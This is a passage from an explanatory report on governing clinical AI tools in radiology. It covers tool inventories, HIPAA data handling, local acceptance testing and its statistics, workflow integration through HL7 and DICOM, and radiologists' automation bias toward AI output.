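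Other published figures give some idea of the scale of the work. Penn Medicine's radiology department spent nearly seven years building its governance process, according to healthsystemCIO's *Penn Medicine’s Cook Says You Can’t ‘Set It and Forget It’* (2026). A facility that starts now can copy much of what Penn had to invent, so it should need far less time. The health system at Duke was investing in roughly 80 AI products of all kinds, according to Wicklund's *How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance* (2025), which draws on an interview with Duke's chief health information officer, Eric Poon.

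The broadest evidence comes from *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025), a study based on interviews with 22 people, most of them radiology staff, at 15 institutions in the United States and Britain between March 2024 and March 2025. The committees differed widely in who sat on them, what they covered and how much power they had. A physicist at one American academic center said the hospital was still writing its policy and had none in force. All but one of the American participants worked at academic centers, which tend to adopt technology early and have more money, so small practices are probably further behind.

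### What the inventory records

The inventory lists every AI tool in use, with a set of records for each. An accreditation reviewer will probably ask for it first, because a reviewer can't choose which tools to examine without it. Coombs and colleagues, writing about ARCH-AI, add a responsible owner, the license terms and the tool's current status to the records that the parameter calls for.

The table below shows a complete entry for BleedFlag, a fictional triage tool that looks for brain hemorrhage on CT. The local test uses the same 1,000 patients as the earlier example of sensitivity and specificity.

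| Field | Entry for BleedFlag | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | BleedFlag 3.3, which replaced 3.2 on September 14, 2026 | Whether the server runs the version on the list |
| Deployment | Live since March 16, 2026, on the hospital's own server, for the emergency department | Whether the tool went live only after testing and approval |
| Intended use | Moves suspected bleeds up the worklist. Does not diagnose | Whether staff use the tool for anything else |
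| Intended population | Patients aged 22 and over | Whether the tool receives scans of anyone younger |
| Handling of output | A radiologist reads every scan. The alert does not enter the patient's record | Whether other staff see results that no radiologist has reviewed |
| Change plan accepted by the FDA | Maker may retrain the model for new scanner types. Version 3.3 falls under this plan | Whether the update stayed within the plan |
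| Local test | Targets: sensitivity 85%, specificity 90%. Version 3.2: 45 of 50 bleeds found, 57 false alarms. Version 3.3, same scans: 46 found, 52 false alarms | Whether staff set the targets first, and tested the current version |
| Routing rules | Head CT without contrast, scanners 1 and 2, age 18 and over | Whether the right scans reach the tool |
| Training log | 34 of 34 radiologists trained on version 3.2, 31 on version 3.3 | Whether anyone uses the tool without current training |
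| Monitoring | Agreement with radiologists' reports: October 94%, November 95%. Review if below 91% | Whether someone looks at the figures and acts on them |
| Logging of responses | Radiologist accepts or rejects each alert. The log stores the answer with the version number | How often radiologists overrule the tool |
| Owner and contacts | Dr. Ana Ruiz, neuroradiologist. Deputy: Sam Lee, imaging IT. Vendor's 24-hour support line | Whether these people know they are responsible |
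| License and status | In use. License ends March 15, 2029 | Whether the hospital pays for tools it has stopped using, or uses tools it has stopped paying for |

Two rows of the entry conflict. BleedFlag's maker intends it for patients aged 22 and over, but the hospital's routing rule sends it scans of patients aged 18 and over. This error is easy to make because the FDA counts patients as pediatric through age 21 for medical devices, while many hospitals treat people as adults from 18. If the hospital does 9,000 of these scans a year and 3% are of patients aged 18 to 21, the tool analyzes 270 scans a year outside its labeled use. The governance group can change the rule or approve the wider use after testing the tool on patients of that age.

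The training log shows a smaller gap, with three radiologists yet to do the required training on version 3.3. A reviewer could check the November duty roster to see whether any of them read head scans that month.

The inventory also helps staff when another department presses radiology to use a tool for something its maker did not intend, a common situation that Coombs and colleagues describe. Staff can point to the recorded use and decline, or treat the requested use as a new tool that needs its own test.

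### Contracts and patient data

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule limits how a facility may use and share patient information, its Security Rule requires safeguards for electronic records, and its Breach Notification Rule specifies whom a facility must tell when patient information is exposed.

A tool in daily use generally needs patient identifiers so that its results can be matched to the right patient. When an outside company handles that information, the facility needs a business associate agreement, a contract that requires the company to protect the data and limits how it may use them. The parameter calls for a signed agreement before the tool goes live and for the facility to verify the company's security. The governance group should look closely at the clause on permitted uses, because permission to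 process scans to find bleeds does not include permission to keep them and train the vendor's next product on them.

Under the parameter, facilities should de-identify data for local testing and model retraining where feasible, using HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" method. This means removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, record numbers and all dates more precise than the year. The facility must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could be used to identify a patient. In a CT scan, the identifiers are mostly in the header, a block of text stored with the images, and a script can delete them. Staff also have to check the images themselves for printed names. Head scans need extra care because software can rebuild a recognizable face from the slices.

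Removing dates makes some checks harder. If a tool's accuracy fell after a scanner upgrade in June, staff can't detect the drop from scans labeled only "2026." One remedy is to replace each patient's identity with a code and keep the key inside the facility. The ACR's Assess-AI registry works similarly. It receives de-identified reports and AI results, and local staff can trace a disputed case back to the patient.

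### Access, encryption and logs

The American College of Radiology asks for data to be encrypted both in transit and in storage, which goes a little further than current law. Under the Security Rule, encryption is an "addressable" safeguard, so a facility that finds it unreasonable in its circumstances may document why and use a suitable alternative. The parameter also limits access to approved users, devices and networks, and recommends multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) where feasible.

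The facility should keep an auditable log of the data each tool accesses. If a thief enters the AI server with a vendor engineer's password, a good log may let the facility show that the thief opened only 40 patients' scans. Without the log, the facility may have to treat every patient on the server as affected, and HIPAA allows at most 60 days from discovery to notify them. Staff should report any unauthorized access to the facility's legal or privacy officer, who decides whether it must also be reported to the federal government.

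The draft lists other laws for the group to consider, including state laws and, for facilities with European ties, the EU's AI Act and data protection rules. The list also includes Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which may mislead readers because it concerns employment discrimination. Title VI of the same act and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act are more relevant to an AI tool that works worse for some groups of patients.

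### What changed in HIPAA in 2026

The Department of Health and Human Services issued a final rule changing the HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026, almost six years after proposing it (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). The rule cuts the time a facility has to give patients their records from 30 days to 15, and requires free transfers to patients' health apps (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Neither change is aimed at AI, but patients who request their records can probably also get any AI results the hospital stores in them, and staff will have only 15 days to find those results.

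An overhaul of the HIPAA Security Rule, proposed by the Department of Health and Human Services in January 2025, would affect AI tools more, but it is not yet law. It would expand the requirements for encryption and multifactor authentication, and require a technology inventory and a network map, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. Facilities would also need written verification of their vendors' security measures at least once a year. The department has moved the expected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

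The existing Security Rule stays in force in the meantime. A facility would lose little by asking vendors for the yearly verification now, since a contract signed in 2027 may well still be in effect when a final rule arrives. The encryption requirement is harder to prepare for because the proposal calls for "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health records, objected to this in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026).

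### How this stage goes wrong

An inventory can omit tools because staff tend to list the ones they bought through the proper channel. A stroke team may have an alert app that the neurology department paid for. Someone may have switched on an AI feature that came with an upgrade to the image archive, or a free trial may still be running. The American College of Radiology has advised practices to ask whether other specialties use imaging AI that the practice does not know about. Staff can find many of the missing tools by comparing the inventory with the hospital's software invoices and with an IT list of every destination to which the image archive sends scans. If the archive sends scans to 14 AI services and the inventory has 11 tools, staff need to account for the other three.

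Version numbers in the inventory go out of date because updating them is tedious. A hospital with 15 tools, each updated every quarter, has 60 version changes a year, or five for every monthly meeting. A committee that tries to discuss them all will soon stop, so it makes more sense for each tool's owner to record the update and repeat the test, and for the committee to discuss only the tools that miss their targets. A reviewer can check the inventory by comparing the versions listed for three tools with those on the servers.

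A perfect approval rate doesn't prove that a committee is a rubber stamp, though it might be one. A radiation oncologist told Ganesh and colleagues that the committee at the oncologist's institution rarely rejected requests and usually sent them back for better documentation or justification. The committee feared that people would go around it if it said no too forcefully. Poon said Duke did not ask for "a mountain of evidence up front" and expected some tools to fail. The University of Wisconsin has also tried almost every tool, according to the American College of Radiology's *Choosing AI*, and staff found that several produced far too many false alarms.

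A hospital can defend approving tools easily if it also removes them easily. A reviewer should therefore count the committee's refusals, the requests it sent back, the conditions it attached and the tools it retired. A committee that approved 12 tools in two years, attached no conditions and retired none of them has probably not examined them closely.

The lack of a named owner may do the most damage, because other faults last longer when nobody is responsible for fixing them. Ganesh and colleagues found no agreement about who should monitor a tool once it is in use. One American radiologist said their hospital trusted vendors to report on performance because it lacked resources. Elsewhere, much of the governance work fell to volunteers, including medical students and residents, who eventually leave. An inventory has this problem if it lists the owner as "Radiology" or as a resident who has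 left. If it names a current staff member, the reviewer can call them and ask when they last looked at the tool's results.

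## Choosing a tool and testing it on local patients

A request for a new tool usually reaches the governance group with the vendor's figures attached. The practice parameter calls for a defined selection process with clinical, technical and business criteria, but leaves most of the method to each practice. Much of the practical advice comes from *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, including the ACR.

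### Whether the department needs the tool

Brady and colleagues advise buyers to start with a problem they actually have. They suggest estimating what share of patients the tool will affect and how much it will change for each one. Suppose a hospital does 9,000 emergency head CTs a year and 5% show a bleed, or 450 patients. If radiologists already open two thirds of those scans within ten minutes, triage software can help at most 150 patients a year. If every scan waited an hour instead, the software could help all 450.

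The license fee is typically a small part of the total cost. The buyer also pays for legal work, servers, integration with existing systems, training and monitoring. Some of the savings may go to someone other than the buyer. For example, a triage tool may shorten hospital stays, which saves the hospital money, while the radiology practice gets benefits such as less fatigue that generally don't cover the tool's price. The practice then has good reason to ask the hospital to pay.

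A facility that gets a free trial of an AI tool still has to test it. When a member asked about such offers at the 2026 annual meeting of the American College of Radiology (ACR), the ACR panel stressed the need for a neutral way to evaluate the tool and recommended the ACR's own registry.

Buyers should also consider what happens when the tool is wrong. Brady and colleagues advise them to ask, for each likely error, how often it will occur, whether anyone will notice, whether that person will correct it, and what harm follows if nobody does. A radiologist can see at once that software has drawn a tumor's outline around a blood vessel. When a triage tool misses a bleed, there is nothing on the screen to notice, so the hospital should require a lower error rate for that tool.

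### Matching the vendor's evidence to local patients

Brady and colleagues name two common faults in developers' evidence: giving one summary number without a range, and showing the software's best diagnoses without saying when it fails. A buyer can ask the vendor for the range and the conditions in which the software fails, and for results by scanner make and by patient age and sex.

The group can then compare the vendor's test patients and scanners with its own. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, want vendors to supply a set of reference scans, the expected results, and limits on how far the tool's results may deviate from them. After installation, a hospital can run these scans to check whether the software works as the vendor intended before checking whether it suits local patients.

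Age is often the hardest thing to match, because the label may not mention it. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 entries on the FDA's list. About 60% gave no patient age in their indications for use, and only 42 devices (4.4%) had labels that specifically covered ages 0 to 17, including 18 of the 723 radiology devices. Another 93 radiology devices had general labels such as "all ages," but none listed a clinical trial that a buyer could check for child participants.

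### Children

AI trained on adults generally does worse on children. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, found 20 studies that applied such software to children's images without adapting it, and 18 of them reported a drop in performance. Tools for lung nodules had a sensitivity of 68% to 100% in adults but 26% to 68% in children. Results were worst in children aged two and under. The direction of the drop is consistent, but its exact size is uncertain because many of the studies were small or came from a single hospital.

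A practice that treats both adults and children can still buy an adult-only tool. Under the parameter, it should then document why it chose the tool and how it will protect the patients the tool leaves out. For a triage tool, the practice could set a routing rule that keeps children's scans away from the software, and assign someone to make sure those scans don't end up at the bottom of the worklist when the AI moves adults' scans up.

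If the practice wants to use the tool on children anyway, it should first test it on children and state how many newborns, infants, older children and adolescents the sample contains. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a commercial adult tool on 958 consecutive chest X-rays of children aged 2 to 14. One radiologist read all the images for the study, the original reports from pediatric radiologists served as a second reading, and the team settled disagreements by consensus. The study is a good model for a local test, although some of its authors worked for the tool's maker. Its sample included no babies, so a hospital could not use the result to justify running the tool on them.

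A pediatric sample may also need to cover different body parts. In *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*, three commercial tools found 88% to 95% of the fractures and other injuries on X-rays of children's lower legs and forearms. They found 73% to 92% of those on elbow X-rays.

Finding enough children with the condition is often the main difficulty. BleedFlag, the fictional triage tool in the sample inventory, received about 270 scans a year from patients too young for its label. Even if 5% of those scans showed bleeds, that would be only 13 or 14 a year.

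### AI Central and its error calculator

The ACR runs a free online directory, AI Central, where a practice can search for FDA-cleared imaging AI by anatomy, disease or vendor. The directory omits AI built into scanners, according to the ACR's *Radiologists Will Adapt*. ACR staff take the basic information from the public summaries of 510(k) applications. Manufacturers that add details about their training data through the voluntary Transparent-AI program get a badge on their listing, the ACR explains.

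AI Central is a good place to draw up a shortlist, but it inherits the gaps in the FDA's summaries. It could also lose much of its content if the FDA adopts a proposal to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from 510(k) review. *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology's letter to the FDA about the proposal, warns that exempted products would have no public summaries and asks the FDA to require a published information sheet for each one instead.

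In 2026 the ACR added an error calculator, with which a practice can predict how a commercial tool will behave given how common the disease is among its own patients, according to the American College of Radiology. Prevalence matters mainly through its effect on PPV, the share of alerts that are correct. The University of Florida's *Understanding Key Classification Metrics* (2026) gives the formula in terms of true and false positives. In terms of figures that a buyer can look up, it is:

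PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and run it on 2,000 scans in each of two settings.

| | 30% of scans positive | 3% of scans positive |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with the disease | 600 | 60 |
| Correct alerts | 540 | 54 |
| Scans without the disease | 1,400 | 1,940 |
| False alarms | 70 | 97 |
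| PPV | 540 of 610, or 89% | 54 of 151, or 36% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second, nearly two of every three alerts are false. Radiologists who expected the vendor's 89% would probably think the tool was broken.

Published results show the same effect. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports a PPV of roughly 50% to 61% for brain-bleed software among unselected emergency patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* describes a test at a referral center in which 62.7% of the scans showed a bleed, and cautions that this may have inflated the PPV. At that prevalence, the tool in the table would have a PPV of 97%.

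Nina Kottler, a radiologist who helped write both the practice parameter and the joint societies' statement, has suggested comparing a tool's PPV on local data with its PPV in the FDA dataset. If the local PPV is equal or higher, the tool may succeed in practice, AuntMinnie's *CMIMI* reported. This rule is safe but too strict for many hospitals. Coombs and colleagues write that disease is commonly rarer among a hospital's patients than in the data behind the clearance, so a tool that works as promised will often have a lower PPV locally. A fairer test is to calculate the expected PPV from the vendor's sensitivity and specificity and the local prevalence, then compare the local PPV with it.

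A hospital can also raise the PPV by choosing which scans the tool receives. Collapsed lungs are more common among inpatients than among all patients who have a chest X-ray, so Brady and colleagues suggest running a collapsed-lung tool on inpatients only. Radiologists then get fewer false alarms, but no AI help with outpatients.

### The acceptance test, step by step

Staff should set targets before they see the results, because afterwards they will be tempted to decide that whatever the tool achieved is good enough, especially if the hospital has already signed the contract. The targets should reflect what radiologists need from the tool and, where it matters, differ between patient groups. For software that outlines organs, *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, suggests scores for how well the AI's outline overlaps an expert's; sensitivity is the wrong measure for this task.

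The targets also need to define what counts as a success. *SpineMAE* cites results for an algorithm that won a competition to find broken vertebrae in the neck. On scans from outside the competition, it flagged 86% of the patients who had a fracture but only 58% of the individual fractured vertebrae. A hospital that required "sensitivity of at least 80%" without specifying patients or vertebrae could pass or fail the same software.

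Next the staff draw a sample that reflects the scanners, protocols and patients the tool will be used with. It should include blurred scans and scans of patients with surgical clips, because the tool will have to process these too. *ESR Essentials* also recommends using data that was not used to develop the algorithm. If the hospital once gave scans to the vendor, it should leave those out.

Someone must then establish the correct answer for each scan. The strongest method is to have two experts read every scan separately and a third settle disagreements, using results from surgery, pathology or later scans where they exist. The experts should not see the AI's output, since people tend to go along with a machine's suggestion. At two minutes a scan, reading 1,700 scans would take each of the first two experts about 57 hours.

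Facilities can save expert time by comparing the AI's results with the existing radiology reports and having experts re-read only the scans where the two disagree. However, a bleed missed by both the tool and the original radiologist then counts as a correct negative, which makes the measured sensitivity too high. Re-reading a random 200 of the scans that both called normal would show roughly how common such misses are.

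When the staff count the tool's results, they should include the scans it failed to process. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* describes a hospital where software that looks for unexpected clots in the lungs never analyzed 21.3% of the eligible scans. Its sensitivity was 65.6% on the scans it analyzed and 60.0% on all eligible scans, which is the figure that matters to patients. The staff should also break the results down by scanner and patient group, though a group with only a few positive cases will give a very rough estimate.

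Reviewing the disagreements shows why the tool fails. If harmless calcium deposits caused most of BleedFlag's false alarms, the hospital could teach its radiologists to expect them. Brady and colleagues also propose an "enhanced detection rate," the number of true findings that only the AI caught divided by the number of reports that mention the disease. If radiologists reported 50 bleeds and the tool correctly found 3 more, the rate is 6%.

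The same statement encourages hospitals to collect "WOW cases," striking examples of the tool's value, and to weigh them against the false alarms. These cases can help persuade skeptical colleagues, but they are poor evidence for the decision itself, because the hospital would be giving weight to its most impressive cases, which the statement criticizes developers for doing.

The group can accept the tool, reject it, or accept it with limits, such as leaving out one scanner. It may also be able to change the cut-off at which the tool raises an alert. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, caution that this depends on whether the product's specifications permit it, and that retraining the model will almost always require the vendor and a regulatory review. After changing a cut-off, the hospital should test again on new scans, because a cut-off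 chosen for its results on one sample will usually do a little worse on the next.

### How many scans are enough

BleedFlag found 45 of the 50 bleeds in its local test, a sensitivity of 90%, against a target of 85%. But another 50 patients might have given 42 or 48. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval, and a common choice for proportions is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p in n cases, its two ends are:

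[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence

If the tool detects 45 of 50 bleeds, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 79% to 96%, so the hospital can't rule out that the true sensitivity is several points below its target. Testing on four times as many bleeds would narrow the interval by about half.

| Bleeds in sample | Bleeds found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Consecutive scans needed if 3% have a bleed | Time at 9,000 scans a year |
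|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | About 1,700 | 10 weeks |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | About 6,700 | 9 months |

The number of positive scans limits how precisely a test can measure a tool's accuracy, since negative scans are plentiful. The smaller test includes more than 1,600 scans with no bleed, enough to estimate a specificity of 95% to within about one percentage point. A practice that reports testing a tool on 1,700 scans may therefore have a precise estimate of its false-alarm rate but only a rough one of its miss rate. An accreditation reviewer should ask how many of the scans were positive.

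### Enriched and pooled samples

A hospital can avoid reading thousands of normal scans by building an enriched sample, in which disease is more common than among its usual patients. It might search its old reports for 200 scans with a bleed and add 200 without one. Its experts would then read 400 scans instead of 6,700, and the interval for sensitivity would be just as narrow.

But the PPV in such a sample doesn't show how often alerts will be correct in daily work. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* used scans of 155 patients with a neck fracture and 173 without. The AI had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 91.9%, so about 91% of its alerts in that sample were correct. If 3% of patients had a fracture, about 26% of its alerts would be correct.

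Enrichment can also make the sensitivity look higher than it is. A search of old reports finds only the bleeds that a radiologist noticed and described, which tend to be the easier ones. If staff pick normal heads rather than a random selection of negative scans, they will leave out the old strokes and surgical changes that cause false alarms.

Several hospitals can instead pool their cases, which is often the only option for a rare disease or for children. But a good average can hide poor results at one hospital. Suppose four hospitals contribute 50 bleeds each, and the tool finds 48 at each of three hospitals and 36 at the fourth. The pooled sensitivity is 180 of 200, or 90%, with an acceptable confidence interval. At the fourth hospital, sensitivity is only 72%, and even the upper end of its interval, 83%, is below an 85% target. Pooling works best between hospitals with the same scanners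 and protocols, and each hospital should still analyze its own cases separately.

### Past scans, silent running and limited release

All of these calculations apply to a retrospective test, in which the hospital runs the tool on scans it has already reported. This puts no patient at risk, and staff can repeat it. But it can't show whether new scans will reach the tool or how long results will take to come back.

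Silent running, also called shadow mode, is a way to answer those questions. The tool processes new scans as they arrive, but the clinicians caring for the patients don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in Britain's National Health Service that began this way, with chest X-ray software that helps prioritize possible lung cancers. The team reviewed the outputs afterwards and used them to choose the settings and prepare the formal safety documents.

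Because silent running includes every eligible patient, it shows the mix of cases more accurately than a collection of old scans. It is slow when disease is rare. It also can't establish whether the tool saves time or changes decisions, a limit that *High Time for Pathology AI* points out for the same method in pathology. Hospitals have little formal guidance on how to do it. Before the silent period starts, they should decide who will review alerts for bleeds that the radiologist seems to have missed, and how soon.

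In a limited release, a few trained radiologists use the tool on real patients. Under the parameter, this counts as a form of acceptance testing. A hospital can't learn whether the alerts help or annoy people until this stage. But the tool now affects care, and once radiologists have seen an alert, their reports are no longer an independent check on it.

The three methods work best in that order. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay? (2025)*, a framework in the ACR's journal, also starts with offline testing on the institution's own data, then moves to a limited trial and full deployment. A small practice might reasonably shorten the silent stage to two weeks, using it to check the technical connections, and measure accuracy on old scans.

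### Two published tests

*Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* describes a hospital's test of VeriScout, a triage tool for brain bleeds. The researchers compared the tool and the hospital's general radiologists against an expert consensus. VeriScout found 92% of the bleeds, and the radiologists found 88%. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the radiologists. The test included patients who had just had surgery and scans of very poor quality, both of which the developers had excluded from the training data. Including them did not lower the tool's performance. The department connected VeriScout to its image archive and reporting system.

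The expert consensus was worth obtaining because the radiologists found only 88% of the bleeds. If the hospital had treated its routine reports as the truth, it would have counted about one bleed in eight as absent and scored the AI's correct alerts on those scans as false alarms. The results for subtypes are much less certain. VeriScout found 13 of 14 bleeds (93%) around the surface of the brain, a type that may need urgent surgery, but the Wilson interval runs from 69% to 99%.

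The second test was far larger, but its target, agreement with a radiologist, was less useful. According to *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals*, a public hospital tried its AI tools on 10,000 past cases, with two expert radiologists reading each one and a third settling disagreements. For the next three months, the AI and a radiologist read new scans independently. When they agreed on more than 90% of cases, the hospital deployed the tools in full, with monthly audits.

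Testing on old cases and then on new ones was sound, but the 90% agreement target was flawed, at least for rare diseases. If 3% of patients have a bleed, a tool that never raises an alert will agree with a perfect radiologist 97% of the time.

Voter and colleagues tested Aidoc's commercial tool for detecting neck fractures on 1,904 scans, most of them without a fracture. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Model for Accurate Detection and Classification* reports that the tool was right on 91% of the scans. That accuracy would have met the hospital's target, but the tool's sensitivity was 55%, so it missed nearly half of the fractures.

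### Whether every site should retest a cleared product

Awais and Rehman argue that every radiology department should test its AI tools locally, just as hospitals track which antibiotics work against the bacteria in their own wards because results from another city may not apply. A department without data scientists can still assemble a representative set of scans, compare the AI with its radiologists or a better standard, and check the results across its main scanners. Awais and Rehman concede that the analogy with antibiotic testing is imperfect, since laboratories have standard methods for testing bacteria and radiologists often disagree about the right answer.

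Others doubt that every site can do this. Brady and colleagues call local testing essential but accept that a statistically rigorous test "may not be feasible." They say a hospital should at least compare its patients and scanners with those in the vendor's study. If they are similar, the hospital can rely on the published figures with some confidence.

In a February 2026 letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (ACR) said that insurers pay nothing specifically for testing AI and that most practices, particularly small ones, "will necessarily rely on manufacturers' assurances." Three months later, the ACR's Council adopted a parameter under which all practices should evaluate AI with local data. In the letter, the ACR was arguing against shifting work from the FDA to hospitals, so it had a reason to stress the burden of testing. Even so, it is hard to see how a practice that cannot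 check its tools could meet the parameter.

The neck-fracture tool suggests that a comparison on paper might not reveal that a tool is going to fail. Mahmood and colleagues note that some of the errors Voter's team found had no known cause, and a hospital can't look for a mismatch that nobody has identified. A paper comparison also couldn't have revealed that a fifth of the scans in the lung-clot study would never get an analysis.

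The best argument against local testing is that small samples give unreliable results. Suppose many small hospitals each test a tool on 50 positive scans and accept it if it finds at least 85% of them. If the tool's true sensitivity is 90%, about 12% of the hospitals will reject it by chance. If its true sensitivity is 80%, about 19% will accept it. With 200 positive scans each, those error rates fall to about 1% and 4%. A hundred small tests of the same product can therefore take a lot of work and produce many wrong verdicts, when one large shared test would have given a better estimate.

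However, a small test is quite good at detecting a very inaccurate tool. A tool that finds only 55% of fractures has almost no chance of passing a test with 50 positive cases. It therefore makes sense for groups of hospitals, or a registry, to measure a product's accuracy precisely, and for each site to run a smaller test to check that the product doesn't perform very badly on its own scanners. This arrangement is compatible with the parameter, which sets no minimum sample size and lets practices draw on regional partners. The ACR has not yet said whether its reviewers will accept a shared test. If they don't, a practice that sees 20 brain bleeds a year may be unable to apply.

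## Connecting the tool to clinical work and training its users

Once the governance group accepts a tool, IT staff connect it to the hospital's imaging systems so that scans reach it automatically. Radiologists and technologists have to learn what the tool does, how it tends to fail, and how to work when it is down.

### From the scanner to the report

Suppose an emergency physician orders a head CT at the hospital that runs BleedFlag, the fictional triage tool. The order reaches radiology as a message in HL7 (Health Level Seven), a family of standards for exchanging orders, results and patient details between hospital systems. After the scan, the scanner sends the images to the archive in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard format for storing and sending medical images. Each file's header lists details such as the type of scan, the scanner and the patient's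 age. A router checks these details against the hospital's rules and, if the scan qualifies, copies it to the AI server.

BleedFlag analyzes the images and sends its result to the archive and the worklist. The radiologist reads the scan, accepts or rejects any alert, and dictates a report, which goes to the medical record as another HL7 message. Some tools also need facts from the record, such as an earlier diagnosis. They can request these through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a newer HL7 standard that lets programs fetch individual items of data over the web.

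Two products that use these standards can still fail to work together because the standards leave many choices open. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an international initiative, publishes profiles that specify those choices for particular tasks, including running AI on images and returning the results. The American College of Radiology suggests keeping the tool's routing rules together with the vendor's test reports and claims of conformance to these profiles.

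Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes poor integration from the view of a radiologist reading one chest CT. One tool writes its findings into the archive, another posts a risk score in its own worklist, and a third needs a separate login. The article draws on the founder of a company that sells a remedy, but its description is likely to be believable to people who have used several hospital systems at once.

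### Misrouted and rejected scans

Fresh blood and contrast dye both look bright on CT, so a scan with contrast that reaches BleedFlag by mistake may set off a false alarm. The radiologist will see that error, but a scan that never reaches the tool is harder to notice. Suppose the CT team renames a protocol on scanner 2 from "head" to "brain," but the routing rule still selects only scans labeled "head." Every head scan from scanner 2 then bypasses BleedFlag, and no error message appears because the router is working as configured. If scanner 2 does 10 of the hospital's 25 head scans a day, a daily comparison of eligible scans with analyzed scans would show the loss the next morning.

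The tool may also reject a scan it receives, perhaps because the patient moved or some images are missing. The ACR encourages manufacturers to show whether a tool has analyzed or rejected each scan, and why. On the worklist, "not analyzed" has to look different from "no bleed suspected." If both appear as a blank space, radiologists will probably assume the tool found no bleed in either case. A technologist who knows what input the tool needs can resend missing images within minutes. If a radiologist can read the scan well, repeating it just so the tool can analyze it would expose the patient to more radiation for little benefit.

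Even flawless routing may not help patients if the main delay comes later. The LungIMPACT trial tested AI that moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue, on more than 93,000 X-rays requested by primary care doctors at five English hospital groups. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reported that this did not shorten the time to a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists finished their reports sooner, but the median wait for a CT was 53 days with or without prioritization, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026). The result doesn't carry over directly to emergency departments, which act on brain bleeds much faster, but it gives hospitals reason to find out where their patients wait before connecting a triage tool.

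### How radiologists respond when the AI is wrong

Hospitals count on the radiologist to catch the AI's mistakes. But people tend to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

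*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial AI tool and its actual mistakes. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain MRI scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan both with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. When using the AI, they looked at its marks before the original images. The AI gave a false alarm on ten of the scans.

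| Result | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Dratsch: mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Kim: false alarms dismissed with certainty, read without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| Kim: false alarms dismissed with certainty, read with AI | 23% | 47% | 63% |

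Experience helped in both experiments but gave full protection only in the second, where the senior group was just three people. With the AI, the least experienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 false alarms, compared with 9 without it. But they also found every real aneurysm with it, up from 69%, so a department that took the tool away from its juniors to protect them from false alarms would lose a large benefit.

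For experienced readers, false alarms may be less dangerous than missed cancers, because a radiologist can inspect a mark and reject it, but nothing prompts a second look when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a 2026 study in which Adnan Taib and colleagues tested radiologists on 60 mammograms. For the 14 in which the AI had missed the cancer, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they read with the AI, and eye tracking showed that they searched these images less. For the 14 with a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it.

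These percentages do not predict how often automation bias occurs in a clinic, because the researchers chose or created far more AI errors than a working tool would make, and most of the experiments had few readers. Frequent errors might also make readers more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is wrong once a month.

### When to show the output

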